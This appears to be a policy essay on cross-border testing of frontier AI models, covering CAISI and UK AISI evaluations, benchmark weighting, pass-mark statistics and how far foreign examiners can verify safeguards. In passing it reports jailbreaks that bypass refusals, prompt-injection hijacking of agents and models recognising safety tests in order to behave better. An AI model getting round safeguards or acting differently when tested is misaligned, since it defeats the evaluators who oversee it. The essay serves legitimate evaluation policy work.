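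The design was more careful the following April, when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five fields before seeing any results. Two of the nine were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on their answers. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only two months old.

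CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that an examiner can test a model's capabilities and safeguards with only its weights. (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.) CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face without using Zhipu's own service. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, with credit for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. In a separate check of safeguards on ten of these tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

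For the American half of that comparison, CAISI tested versions of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that ordinary customers can't get, with the outer filters switched off. An examiner in Beijing or Berlin with only a public account would have tested the models and their filters together, and might have underestimated what the American models can do.

### Criticism of CAISI's neutrality

Chinese developers have some reason to distrust these tests. When CAISI published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also has a mandate to help keep the United States ahead in AI. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI found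 a widening one.

Brand and Lambert (2026) make a more specific criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, tracing most of V4 Pro's poor result to three benchmarks: one on cybersecurity, one on abstract reasoning and a private one on programming. CAISI weighted each field equally, and each benchmark equally within its field. These three would therefore make up half of the total weight across the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 Pro, because two of them were the only tests in their fields. Chinese models have stayed three to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks.

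Because CAISI chose its benchmarks early, it couldn't drop tests after seeing the scores, but it could still have chosen tests on which American models were likely to do well. The private benchmark is hard to train for because it is secret, but DeepSeek can't check it for mistakes. Institutes in several countries could hold the same secret test and compare results, which would reduce this problem without publishing the questions.

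A safety floor can avoid much of this argument because it depends on whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing, not on who is ahead or by how many months. CAISI's results on that question are easier to check, because anyone with enough chips can download GLM-5.2 and test it on the same 41 browser flaws.

### Joint testing by national institutes

A test by several governments should be harder to dismiss as one country's politics. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a Chinese model by the British and American institutes. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their results on 23 July, when a bad result could in principle still have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights. They ran only a selection of tests because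 of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

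The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI alone had given it 21.4 percent, with a stated error of 0.9 points. The setups probably differed a little. The 2.6-point gap hardly matters when the best models score more than 50 percent, but under a legal limit of 23 percent, the same model would have passed one test and failed the other. A common floor therefore needs both a common list of questions and a common setup, including how long the model may work and which tools it can use.

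Britain and the United States are also close allies, so their agreement won't do much to persuade Beijing. An international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises since late 2024, but China wasn't among its founding members. Some private American and Chinese groups do work together. FAR.AI, an American research group, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, held a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai this summer. A joint test by CAISI and a Chinese laboratory, on one American and one Chinese model, would be much better evidence that a common test is possible.

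### What Western and Chinese frameworks have in common

The two sides would first have to agree on what to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, none of them from mainland China. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. The main Chinese counterpart is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and have since updated. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and large-scale persuasion. The EU's Code of Practice covers nearly the same four areas, but also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai framework is closer to the EU's code on persuasion than most American companies' frameworks are, since only Google DeepMind and Nvidia name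 manipulation in METR's list of the threats each company covers.

The Shanghai framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The February 2026 edition also tests whether models deceive people strategically or copy themselves.

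Some of the tests used in different countries are already the same. For biology, the Shanghai framework prescribes LAB-Bench, a public set of questions on practical laboratory research that Anthropic also used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The thresholds differ more than the subjects they cover, even among American companies. As of December 2025, a model reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gave a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta's threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might stay below it if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks also differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave below a threshold.

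*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers for testing than developers of closed models, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after release. Zhipu's staff wrote the framework with Concordia AI, so at least one leading Chinese developer accepts in principle that open-weight models like its own need a wider safety margin, although the framework is voluntary.

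China and the United States conflict over content rules. China's security assessment for public chatbots requires them to uphold "core socialist values", and the national standard lists 31 categories of risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that the standard's sample test questions treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". CAISI also tests models for political content, and found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The same answer about Xinjiang could therefore help a model pass China's assessment but count against it in CAISI's test.

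A common core would include tests for loss of control and for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would leave political content to each country. Its thresholds would name a task. A model meets the cyberattack threshold in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) if it solves, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Laboratories in Shanghai and London could both test whether a model meets that threshold, even if their governments disagreed about whether eight hours was the right number.

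Researchers disagree about how much governments agree on AI safety. Zhang and colleagues see the EU, American states and China converging on similar safety policies. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that governments use shared words such as "safety" for incompatible ideas. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure for the state to manage. These differences could cause a lot of trouble in a treaty but should cause less in technical testing, because two governments can agree on how many browser flaws a model exploited without agreeing on what safety means.

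### What a pass mark proves

Suppose examiners send Lintang's model 300 requests for help with nerve agents, and it refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, the examiners set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

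*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the model passes all 300 trials, the examiners can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so they would need roughly 470 trials to support the same statement.

Many published tests are too small for a pass mark like this. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests has 30 items, so even a perfect score would only support the claim that the failure rate is below 10 percent. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 flaws, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent on similar flaws. Repeating the same 30 requests ten times each doesn't solve the problem, because the 300 answers are not independent.

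A 1 percent failure rate is not very safe, because someone who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer. To support a failure rate below one in 100,000, examiners would need 300,000 trials without a failure. Software can run that many, but another model would have to grade most of the answers, and it would make mistakes too.

The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, but attackers look for requests that don't. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 percent once they used a simple attack. No number of direct requests would have revealed this. CAISI found a smaller difference when it tried to hijack agents based on GLM-5.2 with hidden instructions. None of 31 published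 attacks worked, but a program that kept adapting its attacks to the model had some success. A pass mark should therefore specify the attackers' effort, for example in expert hours, as well as the number of trials.

Models can also be inconsistent from one try to the next. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts, so a single attempt would most likely have missed this ability. Refusals vary too. British testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request a few times. A safety test that asks each question only once could therefore overestimate how reliable a model is.

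A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it is a harder problem, because more trials of the same kind would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found several Chinese models could recognise safety tests, and that Kimi did so 60 percent of the time. American models do this too. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An examiner who has the weights can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but the methods are still immature.

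Tests of ability can go wrong in the opposite direction, because a model that fails to build a working attack may lack the skill or may have been given poor tools. Brand and Lambert complain that CAISI used a simple standard setup instead of the software that developers train their models to work with. They want a fairer ranking, but the problem matters more for safety, because a weak setup can let a dangerous model pass. METR's example framework would give outside evaluators the model's reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. For a closed model, only the developer can provide these.

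### What a foreign examiner can check

| Part of the floor | Access needed | Possible without the home state's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Weights, or a closed model without its filters | Yes for open models; for closed ones, only if the developer cooperates |
| Tests for loss of control | The same, plus presence for agents that only staff use | Partly, and a pass is weak evidence |
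| Safeguards against misuse | Public interface | Yes, for the version on sale |
| Protection of the weights | Presence | No |
| Incident reports | Records, and presence to find missing reports | Only when somebody outside notices the incident |
| An order to stop a release | Public interface | Yes for a public service; no for internal use |

An outsider can often measure the result of a safeguard but not check how the developer achieved it. Moonshot announced that it had removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking test, while a similar version without such measures scored 90.5 percent. CAISI could download the published model and measure what it can still do, which is the main information needed to apply a floor. But only Moonshot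 has the other version, so nobody else can confirm how much the filtering helped.

The security of model weights can't be tested in a comparable way. The standard in METR's example framework is security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. To check that from Berlin, German officials would have to rely on documents from Lintang or try to steal the weights themselves, which would damage relations with Singapore. Chips that report their workload might eventually confirm how much computing power a training run used, but they wouldn't show who has a copy of the resulting weights.

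Testing from abroad also doesn't treat all developers equally. American officials can examine GLM-5.2 in their own laboratory, down to its individual parameters, but Chinese officials can't do that with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. The difference comes from openness rather than nationality, since Chinese officials can download Amazon's Ergo just as easily. But most of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so a floor that relied on outside testing alone would subject Chinese developers to much closer scrutiny. To even this out, American companies would have to give foreign examiners unfiltered versions of their models, perhaps on a secure computer in a third country, and the US government would have to allow it.
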